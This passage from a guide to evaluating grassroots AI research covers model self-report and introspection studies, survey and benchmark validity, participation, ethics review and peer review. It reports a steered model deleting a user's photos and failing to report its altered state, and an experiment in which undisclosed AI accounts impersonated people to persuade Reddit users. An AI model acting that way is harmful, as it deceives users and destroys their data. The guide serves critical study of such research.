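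A random sample drawn from outside the group, with a published response rate, would help. Failing that, the group could include a question whose answer for the general population is already known and see how far its members differ. It could also make a narrower claim, such as "Of the 200 members who answered, 81% said yes," which is true and from which the group can learn something about itself.

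### Transcripts in which a model describes itself

A report that consists of conversations with a chatbot may pass stage one, because the chatbot's words are real output. It is much less certain that those words are evidence about the model, partly because the prompt influences the answer so much.

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, asked seven models the same question about their subjective experience after different opening instructions. After an opening that told them to focus on their own focusing, the models claimed some experience in 66–100% of trials, with 50 trials per model. After openings about Roman history or about consciousness as a concept, or with no opening, six of the seven made such claims in 0–2% of trials. The exception, Claude 4 Opus, claimed experience in every trial with no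 opening but in only 22% of trials after the opening about consciousness. By choosing the opening, anyone could have used these models to "show" either that chatbots report an inner life or that they deny one.

The opening prompt that produced the claims never mentioned consciousness, so a prompt can lead a model to an answer without stating it. Prompts can also lead a model towards denial. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports a denial rate of 92.0% when the prompt already included a statement that the model had no inner life. Readers therefore need to see the whole conversation, including any standing instructions, and to know whether memory was on.

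Authors also choose which conversations to publish. Chatbot output is normally partly random, so the same prompt gives different answers each time it is run. If a prompt produces a striking answer in one run out of five, a person who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one. A report should give the number of runs, publish them all, and explain how the authors chose the ones they quote.

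Repeating a prompt shows how much a model's answers vary at random, but not how much they depend on the wording. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) tests for each separately by giving models identical scenarios again after three to four weeks and by varying how the story is told. A model that makes the same choice on identical prompts but a different one when the story changes is sensitive to framing, even though it would look consistent in a hundred runs of one prompt.

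### Do self-reports track anything inside the model?

Even careful transcripts don't establish whether the model's statements depend on its internal state. Researchers can test this because, unlike psychologists, they can alter that state directly and then ask the model about it.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) provides the best evidence that models have some access to their own states. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a word such as "dust", added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the word in about 20% of trials, before it had written anything that could have given the word away. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.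 The model often added vivid details about how the thought felt, but Lindsey warns that it may have made these up. When he asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected word.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) provides evidence for introspection using a stricter design. The injection stopped before the question, and the visible text was the same with or without it, yet under some prompts the models' answers still carried information about which concept had been injected. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and where it says the injection occurred.

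Other tests have failed to find the ability. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computation of eight models whose weights anyone can download, and asked the models whether anything had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, their answers distinguished altered from unaltered runs no better than guessing. Yet the information was present in the models' internal activity, where a simple classifier called a linear probe detected the alterations with 75% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another. A model that Ferrara had trained to report such changes got all 200 test runs right.

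Ferrara's follow-up, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), added to models a pattern of activity that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. The largest model he tested then chose to delete a user's photographs rather than switch on a desk lamp in 80–83% of trials, compared with 16–29% when he added a sadness pattern. When he asked what had changed, the model named pain in none of 2,880 trials. This means that a transcript in which a chatbot says it feels nothing is also poor evidence, though the experiment doesn't show that the model suffered.

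Asking models to rate their own states on a scale has problems too, though it looks more scientific than conversation. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, and compared the ratings with probe measurements of the same states. Even where they found a reliable link, the state before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, while the state after it explained 13.6%. Asking for a rating had changed the state, and a neutral question about the length of the last reply changed it just as much.

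In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models an impossible task and had them rate their distress from 1 to 7 at every step. The models could use a tool that was described as relieving "processing strain" but had no effect on the task. After using it, they rated their distress 1.17 points lower on average, so the ratings did not track how the task was going. Szeider notes that the ratings may have been false, or may have followed a real state that a description can change.

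Contreras tested whether AI models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. He had 25 models answer 300 statements about their own habits 30 times each, and their answers were extremely stable. He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between self-description and human rating was 0.09, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Self-reported wordiness matched the ratings best, at 0.40, but even that figure is uncertain with only 25 models. If a group asks a chatbot the same question 30 times and gets the same answer, it has shown that the answer is consistent, but not that it is true.

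These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ferrara's models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and he leaves the question open for larger and closed ones. Lindsey's best results came from the most capable models he tested, and companies have since released much stronger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews earlier work, also calls the evidence mixed. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements of grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Some models probably have some access to some of their internal states. But even Lindsey's best model failed on about four trials in five, under conditions designed to help it, and someone chatting with a model at home can't tell which of its statements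 about its internal states are accurate.

### How unstable the survey answers are

Some groups give a model a questionnaire about values instead of discussing feelings with it. The resulting number looks more reliable than a transcript, but small choices in the questionnaire's design can change it.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models. It varied the format by reversing the order of the answer options or by asking for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the typical gap between countries on the same questions, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A report that a chatbot "thinks like an American" may therefore depend on the order in which the answer options were listed.

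Khan and colleagues also re-examined a well-known claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. The original researchers had made the model choose between lives in two countries. When Khan and colleagues used a four-point scale with no neutral option, they too got a ranking of countries. When they added a midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair. This shows that the ranking depended on forcing a choice, although it isn't an exact replication because their scoring differed from the original.

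The order of options can reverse a trend. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of opinions and measured how far the models' agreement shifted. Reversing the order of the options usually reversed the direction of the shift.

How a study samples a model's answers can also change its result. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared models' answers with those of real populations, on a distance measure where the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart and Germany and Iran 0.069. The model Mistral was 0.022 from the American public when he let it reason before answering and sampled many of its answers, but 0.188 away when he took only its most probable response, far more than the distance between Germany and Iran. He recommends taking dozens of samples.

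Comparing options in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, removes some of these problems, but the answers still depend on the task the question is part of. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million such choices from five models. They asked the question both on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The task changed the answers far more than rewording or randomness did. The models' implied exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. But the broad order of priorities stayed the same, so a claim that a model ranks one category of outcomes above another is safer than a claim about exact ratios.

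Models' decisions in concrete scenarios also seem more consistent than their answers to questionnaires. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that rewording a standard values questionnaire changed models' scores by 9.3% on average, relative to their mean, while rewording scenarios in which the model had to decide what to do changed them by only 2.5%. This evidence is limited because the study kept randomness off and rewording is a milder change than a new task. Still, a group that wants to know what a model values would do better to use scenarios that require a decision than a questionnaire.

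A claim that a model "holds" a value needs support from results with the options reversed, with a neutral answer available, in several wordings, and in at least two kinds of task. Khan and colleagues also recommend preregistration, because an author who tries many formats and publishes only one can make a model appear to hold almost any view.

### Home-made benchmarks

A benchmark, such as Spiral-Bench, is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. Readers should ask whether the score measures what the benchmark's name implies, a property researchers call validity.

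Contreras tried to measure models' caution by counting phrases typical of refusals in their replies. But human readers tended to rate the models with more of these phrases as less guarded (a correlation of −0.42), so he dropped the measure. Without the human ratings, he could have published a ranking of models by caution that was partly reversed. A small group can run the same test by having a few people outside the project rate a random sample of replies without seeing the scores.

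Most home-made benchmarks use another language model as the judge. This is cheap, but the model's ratings can differ from people's. In Contreras's study, AI judges' ratings of wordiness correlated strongly with word count (0.87), while human ratings correlated more weakly (0.44). The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness agreed more with the AI judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18). A group that checked a chatbot's claims about itself only against another chatbot's ratings could easily conclude that the claims were accurate.

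The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the results. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested instructions that differed in wording but not in meaning, and found that rearranging the clauses alone moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points. If one chatbot beats another by five points on a benchmark with a single judge prompt, the gap may come from the prompt's wording.

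Authors often report the percentage of replies on which the judge agreed with a human, but this figure can make the judge look more reliable than it is. Suppose the judge and the human each label 10% of replies harmful. If both labelled at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because both labelled a reply harmless. Observed agreement of 85% is barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement. Authors who give the percentage without kappa should also say how common harmful replies were.

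Finally, a score applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Companies change the model behind a product name, and the same model can behave differently in an app and through the interface for developers, because the app adds its own instructions. Khan and colleagues list one of the models they tested as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20241022", where the digits are a release date, so a reader can tell exactly which version it was. The description "We asked ChatGPT" doesn't give enough detail for anyone to repeat the test, or for a policy adviser to tell whether the result applies to anything people still use.

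### Collected cases

One well-documented case from a collection such as the Human Line Project's can refute a company's claim that something never happens. Several cases can show how it happens, for example that problems tend to begin in very long conversations, and so suggest what researchers should measure.

Collections of cases can't show how often a harm happens. Calculating a rate requires the number of people harmed and the number who used the product, and a collection supplies only part of the first number. Suppose a group has verified 300 cases involving a chatbot with 100 million users. The collection would look the same whether the group had found every case, making the rate 3 per million, or only one victim in a hundred had come forward, making it 300 per million.

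For the same reason, comparisons between products or years mislead. The most popular chatbot will probably have the most reported cases even if it is the safest, and reports may jump after a newspaper story because more people have heard where to send them. eggsyntax wrote in 2025 that an increasing number of people were falling for false breakthroughs, and that many more people had been fooled than had made real breakthroughs. Both claims are plausible, but the post gives no count for either.

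Showing that a chatbot caused a delusion is also difficult. A person who became deluded while using a chatbot might have become deluded anyway, and families looking for an explanation may remember the chatbot's part as larger than it was. Dated chat logs help because they show whether the person raised the delusion first and what the chatbot replied. Medical records from before the person started using the chatbot also help. Careful collectors of these accounts state what proof they require, how many accounts they rejected, and how they avoid counting one person twice when a relative and a journalist both submit the story.

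## Judging participation, consent and ethics review

A person whose account appears in a collection of cases may not have known how the group would use it. So a reader who has checked a report's evidence still has to ask how the authors treated the people it describes and how much say those people had.

Many grassroots groups call their work participatory, meaning that the people studied or affected share in decisions about it. Filling in a questionnaire doesn't meet that definition, because respondents have no say in those decisions.

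### Who decided what

Suppose a volunteer group studies people who rely on a chatbot for companionship. The organisers want to know whether the chatbot harms its users, while the users may care more about what happens when the company retires it. Whoever chooses the research question decides which of these concerns the report covers.

Control of the data matters too. Users may be able to see, correct and remove their own chat logs, or one organiser may keep the files on a laptop. It also matters who interprets the logs, because an organiser may code a user's joke as a delusion. Organisers can gain a reputation from a report even if nobody earns money from it, so readers should check who received credit as well as pay. Finally, readers should find out whether users could have stopped publication if they thought the report would hurt them.

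Giving a community the right to stop publication protects people who took a risk by talking, but it would also let the community block a true finding it disliked. For most projects, a sensible compromise is to let people withdraw their own words and to print the community's objections beside the findings, while the authors keep control of the conclusions.

### The main standards

The best-known standard for judging participation is Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which comes from city planning and has eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are what she called tokenism. Citizens have real power only on the top three, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. *Power to the People* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) quotes her warning that participation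 without a transfer of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". A group that polls people and then decides everything itself is on the consultation rung, however it describes the project. Assigning a whole project to one rung can mislead, though, because organisers may let participants choose the question and then keep all the data.

In *Review of Community-Based Research* (1998), Barbara Israel and colleagues drew eight principles from public health work. Under these principles, partners should take part in every phase, learn from each other and share the benefits, and researchers should take the findings back to everyone involved. A group that interviews data workers but never sends them the report fails on the last point, which is one of the easiest to check.

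The European Citizen Science Association's ten principles (2015) put more weight on the science. A project should produce a genuine result, control for its biases, let volunteers take part in several stages if they wish, give them feedback and acknowledge them in publications. It should also evaluate itself, deal with legal and ethical questions, and make its data public where possible.

Openness conflicts with the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. Under CARE, both individuals and the people they belong to have a say over data about them. The Navajo Nation's research review board, for instance, must approve manuscripts as well as studies, so the community can stop publication.

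Birhane and colleagues describe a case from New Zealand in which Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language over ten days in 2018. They refused to share the data because companies with no connection to the language could have used it to shape the language's future. A reader who normally marks a project down for closed data should not do so here, as long as the community made the decision and the authors explain it.

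GRIPP2 (Staniszewska and colleagues, 2017) is a checklist for reporting how patients and the public were involved in research. The long form has 34 items and the short form has five: the aim of involving people, the methods, the results, how far involvement influenced the study, and a critical reflection on what went well or badly. Researchers can complete either form honestly after giving participants almost no power, so GRIPP2 tests only the reporting. It would still improve most grassroots reports, which tend to mention "community input" once without explaining what it changed.

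The standard closest to AI ethics is *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society* (Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Computing Community Consortium, a US body that promotes computing research. It grew out of a two-day workshop in May 2023 with 53 people, about half of them researchers and half members or advocates of communities that AI systems affect. The report recommends that researchers listen first, remember that they are outsiders, ask for consent "early and often", protect confidentiality and bring the results back to the community. It also recommends paying community members, giving them leadership roles, setting clear goals from the start and having a way to put things right if the research does harm.

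One workshop participant wrote a careful, unpaid review explaining the harm that a paper about sex workers could do. The paper came out with none of the suggested changes, and the reviewer had no way to appeal. The workshop kept speakers anonymous, so readers can't check such stories or learn how common they are. The advice was meant for academics, but it applies equally to volunteers who study a community they don't belong to.

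### What participation in AI usually amounts to

Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, collected 80 papers whose authors said they had used participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of those authors. They sorted participation into four modes, in which researchers consult people about their preferences, include them in discussing existing options, collaborate with them on new options, or let them own the process. Delgado's team coded each project separately for why people took part, what they could influence, who they were and how they took part.

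Most projects only consulted participants. All 80 let them influence the user interface, but only 8 let them influence the model itself, and only 8 involved them to shape the system's purpose. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 cases. Of the 68 projects that collected preferences or values through methods such as surveys and interviews, 57 did so only once. One interviewee said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Only three projects involved community members from beginning to end.

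None of the 80 projects let participants reject AI altogether, partly because the sample included only papers that designed an AI system. The study also depends on what authors chose to report. Its numbers are still a useful baseline. A volunteer group that met the same twenty people four times and changed its question after the second meeting has done better on participation than most of the published work.

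Delgado and colleagues also found projects in which teachers stood in for children, actors for patients, and technology employees for people with backgrounds like their own. In other projects, people trained a model on their preferences and the model then voted on their behalf. One researcher who had tried this found that people's priorities changed as they answered, once they began to think about what others needed. The same objection applies to a group that asks a chatbot to role-play "a data worker in Nairobi" and reports the answer as a worker's view.

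Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the appearance of participation to make a project look legitimate. They pointed out that people already take part in AI as unpaid labour, for example when they label images by solving a picture puzzle to log in to a website. Short consultations can also be for show, as when experts hold a workshop because a permit requires one and then ignore the results. They reserved the word "justice" for long partnerships that benefit both sides, and doubted that companies could manage them.

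Volunteers can participation-wash too. A group that polls 200 people on its chat server and then announces a charter "co-created with 200 community members" is presenting respondents as co-authors without asking them.

Birhane and colleagues accept that participation can do good but set limits to it. Some people are always left out, usually those with the least time, literacy or contacts. Private consultations can't replace democratic decisions on matters such as law enforcement, where citizens have rights beyond being asked their opinion. Participation can also strengthen the people already in charge, as when British colonial administrators ruled through local chiefs and claimed that this made their rule legitimate. All seven authors worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind, one of them as an intern, so their warning that companies may exploit community work is harder to dismiss as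 hostility to the industry.

General-purpose models such as GPT-4 raise a further difficulty because nobody can list everyone they will affect. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that such models have a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much any affected community can shape something intended for nearly every use. They reviewed ways of collecting human input, including ratings used to train chatbots and public exercises in writing rules for chatbots, and found that participants had little control over what happened to their answers. They recommend focusing participation on more specific uses. For example, people who need fertility advice could help design a chatbot that gives it, while a wider group sets shared rules and tools for AI in reproductive health.

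The argument for the ceiling rests on selected examples, and a company could raise the ceiling by binding itself to a community's decisions. For now, it gives readers good reason to doubt claims that a community "shaped the values" of a leading model. A claim that nurses decided how one clinic's chatbot should answer is much easier to believe and to check.

Recent studies have tried to involve workers in research about their own jobs. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) comes from a project developed with the African Content Moderators Union. It lists where and when five former moderators and data labellers involved in the project worked, and it aimed partly to produce information the union could use in bargaining. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Jungs de Almeida and colleagues (2026) held repeated workshops in several languages where journalists and activists labelled news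 stories about gender-related violence and discussed what the labels should mean. Labelling is well suited to this kind of participation because employers usually treat labellers as interchangeable.

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), by contrast, reports a survey of Kenyan data workers. The researchers wrote ten questions and sent them through a messaging channel run by a workers' collective. They explained the survey's purpose and how the data would be used, but did not pay respondents. The survey is legitimate, though its respondents were self-selected because the channel was voluntary. The collective's help in reaching people does not by itself make the survey participatory.

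### Three projects against the standards

*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known study by Masakhane, the volunteer network for African languages. It reports that more than 400 people from at least 20 countries joined the network within a year. Masakhane required no qualifications, members voted on meeting agendas, and contributors chose which languages to work on. They produced 46 benchmarks (here, published translation models with test scores), mostly from English into 39 African languages. The author list opens with the symbol ∀, "for all", to credit the whole community, and then names dozens of individuals.

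The large membership figure doesn't show how many people did the study. Thirty-three people (about 8% of members) built the models for the benchmarks, and 11 (fewer than 3%) evaluated the translations. That is normal for volunteer work, but a reader who sees "400 participants" in any report should check how many people did each task.

Speakers' involvement improved the science. Most of the models were trained on JW300, a collection of religious texts, and scored well when tested on similar texts. In ten days the evaluators corrected 707 translations on other subjects, including a COVID-19 survey. The Nigerian Pidgin model had scored 23.29 out of 100 on the religious test, but only 3.03 when the researchers compared its survey translations with the corrected versions. For Igbo the figures were 34.85 and 11.94, while the Yoruba score rose. The two scores use different reference texts, so the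 size of the gap is only a rough guide. But without people who knew the languages, nobody would have seen that the standard test generally overstated how well the models translated.

Masakhane's members had consented to everything it did, but it also used texts from the JW300 dataset without the consent of their owners, who were outside the network. *Masakhane: Use of the JW300 Dataset for Natural Language Processing* describes how lawyers at CIPIT, a research centre in Nairobi, found in 2023 that the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose website the texts came from, prohibited text and data mining. Masakhane's organisers asked for permission and did not get it. CIPIT's *“AI for Good” Case 1* reports that Masakhane stopped using the collection and turned to data that communities create themselves.

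Disputes also arise over how community-made data are licensed and who profits from them. Van Gassen (2026), in *Open but Incompatible*, checked the licences of more than twenty families of African language data and found that data under some common licences can't legally be combined in one published dataset. Another licence forbids altered versions, so the text can't even be labelled. The Carnegie Endowment's (2024) study of the Masakhane community found that the people who create, share and sell language data often have conflicting interests. Birhane and colleagues add that open data let companies profit without giving anything back, which is what the Māori speakers wanted to prevent.

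*Queer In AI* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) is a self-study by Queer in AI, a volunteer organisation for queer researchers, which had about 870 members in more than 47 countries. The organisation dropped its president and officers after two years. Members now propose and run projects in a shared online workspace, where only 4 of 49 active channels are private. Their discussions led to a guide for conference organisers and helped win rules that let transgender authors correct their names on old papers.

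The paper's account of the organisation's finances is unusually frank. In 2022 the organisation spent $100,658. Companies supplied $78,000 of its income, about 81%, and donations and a grant supplied the rest. In 2021 it dropped Google as a sponsor, which cost it $20,000 a year. The paper also discloses that experienced organisers hold more power than newcomers, that everything happens in English, and that meeting times suit Europe and America better than Asia.

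The paper is weaker evidence about queer researchers in general, because its 252 survey respondents chose to answer and had already found the organisation. The organisers also assessed their own work, and an outsider might have judged its impact differently. However, they published facts that count against them, and any group could do the same by publishing its accounts and a list of the people it fails to reach.

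The Data Workers' Inquiry gives participants the most control over content. Workers choose their own questions and the form of the result, which may be an essay, podcast, comic or documentary. The project features 19 data workers across nine countries, including Venezuela, Kenya, Syria and Brazil. Its leader, the sociologist Milagros Miceli, insisted on paying them as researchers rather than as participants. She struggled to find funders because she also wanted the workers to be free to name, and organise against, the companies that exploited them.

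Data Workers' Inquiry's *The Team* lists the project as a joint effort of DAIR, the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin. Professional researchers run it, so it is not grassroots research in the strict sense. Outside money and staff probably made the pay possible. Like any collection of cases, the workers' accounts can't show how common a problem is, but they can document what happened in particular workplaces, which researchers writing a questionnaire in Berlin might never have asked about.

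### When a group speaks for people it has not asked

At the Computing Community Consortium workshop, one participant said that researchers had listed the participant's organisation as a partner in a funding proposal without contacting it. The easiest way to check a claimed partnership is therefore to email the named partner and ask what it did, whether it saw the draft and whether it agrees with the conclusions.

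A reader can then check how many people the group consulted, how it found them and who is missing. "We worked with the disabled community" could mean that the author consulted one friend. The accessibility educator Chancey Fleet, whom Venkatasubramanian and colleagues cite, objected that developers used blind people's needs to justify face recognition without consulting any blind people. She noted that many disabled people value freedom from surveillance as much as anyone else.

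Disagreement in a report is a good sign, because a report in which everybody wants the same thing probably drew on a narrow group of people or left out the dissenters. Searching for other organisations from the same community can show whether they have taken a different position. Queer in AI set a good example when it refused to give the organisers of a 2022 conference in Abu Dhabi the approval they wanted for their safety measures, partly because it would not speak for all queer people.

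None of these checks works for a group that claims to speak for AI systems, since a chatbot's answers are too sensitive to the prompt to serve as a mandate.

### Which research the law covers

The main US regulation on research with human participants, the Common Rule, requires approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the American name for an ethics committee. It applies only to research that a federal agency conducts or funds. Many universities hold all their staff to similar standards, and separate federal rules cover trials of drugs and medical devices. Volunteer researchers without federal funding usually aren't covered by any of these rules. In Maryland, however, state law extends the federal standards to all research on people, whoever funds it.

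University studies, like volunteer ones, may get little ethics review. The Common Rule leaves out journalism and oral history, and exempts many interviews and surveys if the answers can't identify participants or wouldn't harm them if made public. A university researcher who asks adults for their opinions of AI may need only a short form. But someone else at the university normally confirms the exemption, while volunteers decide for themselves that their study is harmless.

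Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, whoever collects them. Its exception for purely personal or household activity does not cover a group that gathers strangers' chat logs for a report. Information about health, religion, politics, sexuality or trade union membership gets extra protection, and a group will often need explicit consent to use it. People can ask to see their data, and can withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. If the group replaces names with codes but keeps the key, the GDPR still applies. The GDPR does not require an ethics committee, and it does little to address whether an interview will distress someone.

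| Project | Does the Common Rule apply? | Does the GDPR apply? |
|---|---|---|
| US volunteers with no federal money interview Americans | No, except in states such as Maryland | Normally no |
| The same volunteers share a federal research grant with a university | Yes, though many interviews are exempt | Normally no |
| German volunteers collect chat logs from people in Germany | No | Yes |
| US volunteers follow the chatbot use of people in France for a year | No | Probably, because they are monitoring behaviour in the EU |

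### Finding a committee

Most ethics committees belong to a university or hospital and review only work by its own researchers. A volunteer group can look for a university partner, whose committee will usually review at least the partner's share of the work, or pay a commercial board. Many boards quote case by case, but a ruling that a study is exempt typically costs several hundred dollars and a full review several thousand, with extra charges for later changes. These fees may exceed a volunteer project's whole budget.

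Skipping review can also prevent publication. Many journals ask for proof of approval or exemption when a study involves people, and committees rarely approve a study after it has finished. A group that may want to submit to a journal needs to get approval or an exemption before the first interview.

In *Unregulated Health Research Using Mobile Devices*, Rothstein, Wilbanks and colleagues (2020) recommended a mixture of education, expert consultation, transparency, self-governance and some regulation to protect participants without discouraging independent research. Vayena and Tasioulas (2013) argued in *Adapting Standards* that oversight of participant-led research should be adapted to the project, since the usual committee process suits some projects badly. Both papers are about health research, but chat logs from people who became deluded can reveal information similar to that in medical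 records.

The case against compulsory review is strongest for low-risk work. A fee and a three-month wait could stop a harmless survey, and committees sometimes spend more effort protecting their institution than protecting participants. Both objections are weak when volunteers collect accounts of psychosis or of an employer's abuses. A clinician or an experienced interviewer, consulted for free, would catch many of the worst mistakes.

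### Approved and still unacceptable

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that a language model had written them. Some claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. In their prompt, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

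A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to the university, the committee called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify it better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, so obeying the rules would have stopped the experiment, but the committee's advice was not binding. The moderators also say that the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

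The researchers replied that they had checked every comment by hand, that telling users would have ruined the test, and that the public needs to know how persuasive such systems are. Their draft reported that the AI comments changed minds several times as often as human ones. The moderators answered that OpenAI had used a saved copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on the forum's users. That undermines the claim that there was no alternative, although a saved copy can't show how someone responds in a live argument.

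After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher but initially defended publication, calling the risks minimal. When the moderators made the affair public in April 2025, strong protests led the researchers to decide against publishing, and the university promised stricter reviews. The experiment had gone through an ethics review, which most volunteer groups lack, but telling the moderators beforehand would have protected the users better. Readers who see an approval number in a report should ask what the committee approved, whether its conditions were binding and whether the researchers kept to the plan.

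### A minimum protocol for chat logs and testimony

A group with no committee and little money can still take the following steps. These steps don't replace legal advice, which a group will need if it works in Europe or if its witnesses have signed non-disclosure agreements.

1. Before collecting anything, write two pages on the question, the data needed and the ways in which someone could get hurt. Ask a person with relevant experience from outside the group, and at least two people from the affected community, to criticise the plan. Publish their main objections with the report.
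2. Collect as little as possible. A study of how delusions begin may need three weeks of conversation, but not a person's whole chat history.
3. Ask separately for permission to store the material, analyse it, quote it, and pass it to other researchers, journalists or companies. Ask again before any new use.
4. Accept chat logs only from the person who wrote them. If a relative offers them, contact that person first. If the person is in crisis, wait, and have the number of a crisis service ready. If the person has died, record who gave permission and avoid direct quotation.
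5. Remove names, usernames, employers, places and exact dates, including those of other people in the conversation. Paraphrase any public post that a search engine could trace. Keep the key to the codes in a separate encrypted file, and don't paste the material into a commercial chatbot unless contributors have agreed to that.
6. Give contributors a date until which they can withdraw, and a date on which the group will delete the raw files. Explain that nobody can recall every copy of a published report, and never put raw logs in a public repository.
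7. Promise only the confidentiality that the group can deliver. A court may order it to hand over its files.
8. Show contributors the passages about them before publication and correct mistakes. Pay them if there is money, disclose it if there isn't, and name them only if they wish.
9. Report how many people the group approached, how many took part and how many withdrew, and who made the decisions. Give the name of someone outside the group who will receive complaints.

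## Getting work reviewed, and what review catches

A group that has treated its participants well can still make mistakes in its analysis, and its own members are badly placed to find them. Peer review is the usual remedy. Many policy advisers use it to decide which research they can cite, so it matters how much reviewers change the work, how often they agree and what they miss.

### What changes between preprint and journal

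Most of the evidence comes from biology and medicine, where researchers can compare a preprint with the version a journal later published. Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles*, scored papers on how completely they reported details such as statistical tests, blinding and conflicts of interest. In random samples from 2016, 76 preprints reported 66.9% of the applicable items, and 76 journal articles reported 71.9%. The team then compared 56 preprints with their published versions and found a similar gain, from 67.6% to 72.3%. In 15 of those pairs, the published version scored lower than the preprint.

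Reviewers may not have caused all the gain. Conflict-of-interest statements appeared in 46% of the preprints and 84% of the published versions, but journals typically require them at submission, before review starts. Without that item, the average gain fell from 4.7 points to 3.3. Complete reporting is also only one part of quality, since a study can describe its methods fully and still reach the wrong answer.

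*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the conclusions in the abstracts of 184 preprints with those in the published versions. A main conclusion changed substantially in 17.2% of the abstracts about COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others, and only one new conclusion contradicted the old one. Similarly, *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* found that 65 of 119 trial preprints differed from the journal article in their outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions, but only 2 changed their main conclusion.

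All these before-and-after comparisons cover only papers that reached a journal. They show that review makes modest changes to work that was good enough to publish, but not how many bad papers reviewers stopped. The authors were also mostly trained life scientists, and a volunteer group running its first survey may have much more to learn from a reviewer.

### When two committees judge the same paper

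In 2021 the programme chairs of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. They sent a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees each, without telling the committees about the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees reached opposite decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Two committees accepting papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%.

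One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. Even so, a paper that one committee accepted was about three times as likely to be accepted by the other as a paper that it rejected (49.4% against 14.9%). Acceptance is therefore evidence of quality, at least as reviewers see it, but many rejected papers would have been accepted with different reviewers.

Some of this disagreement concerned papers that could have gone either way. When the chairs counted decisions marked as borderline as agreement, the disagreement rate fell to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, the two committees disagreed even though each was unanimous. Committees were no more consistent about ethics. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other 22, with only 3 in common. A reader therefore shouldn't assume that a technical conference has checked how a study treated people.

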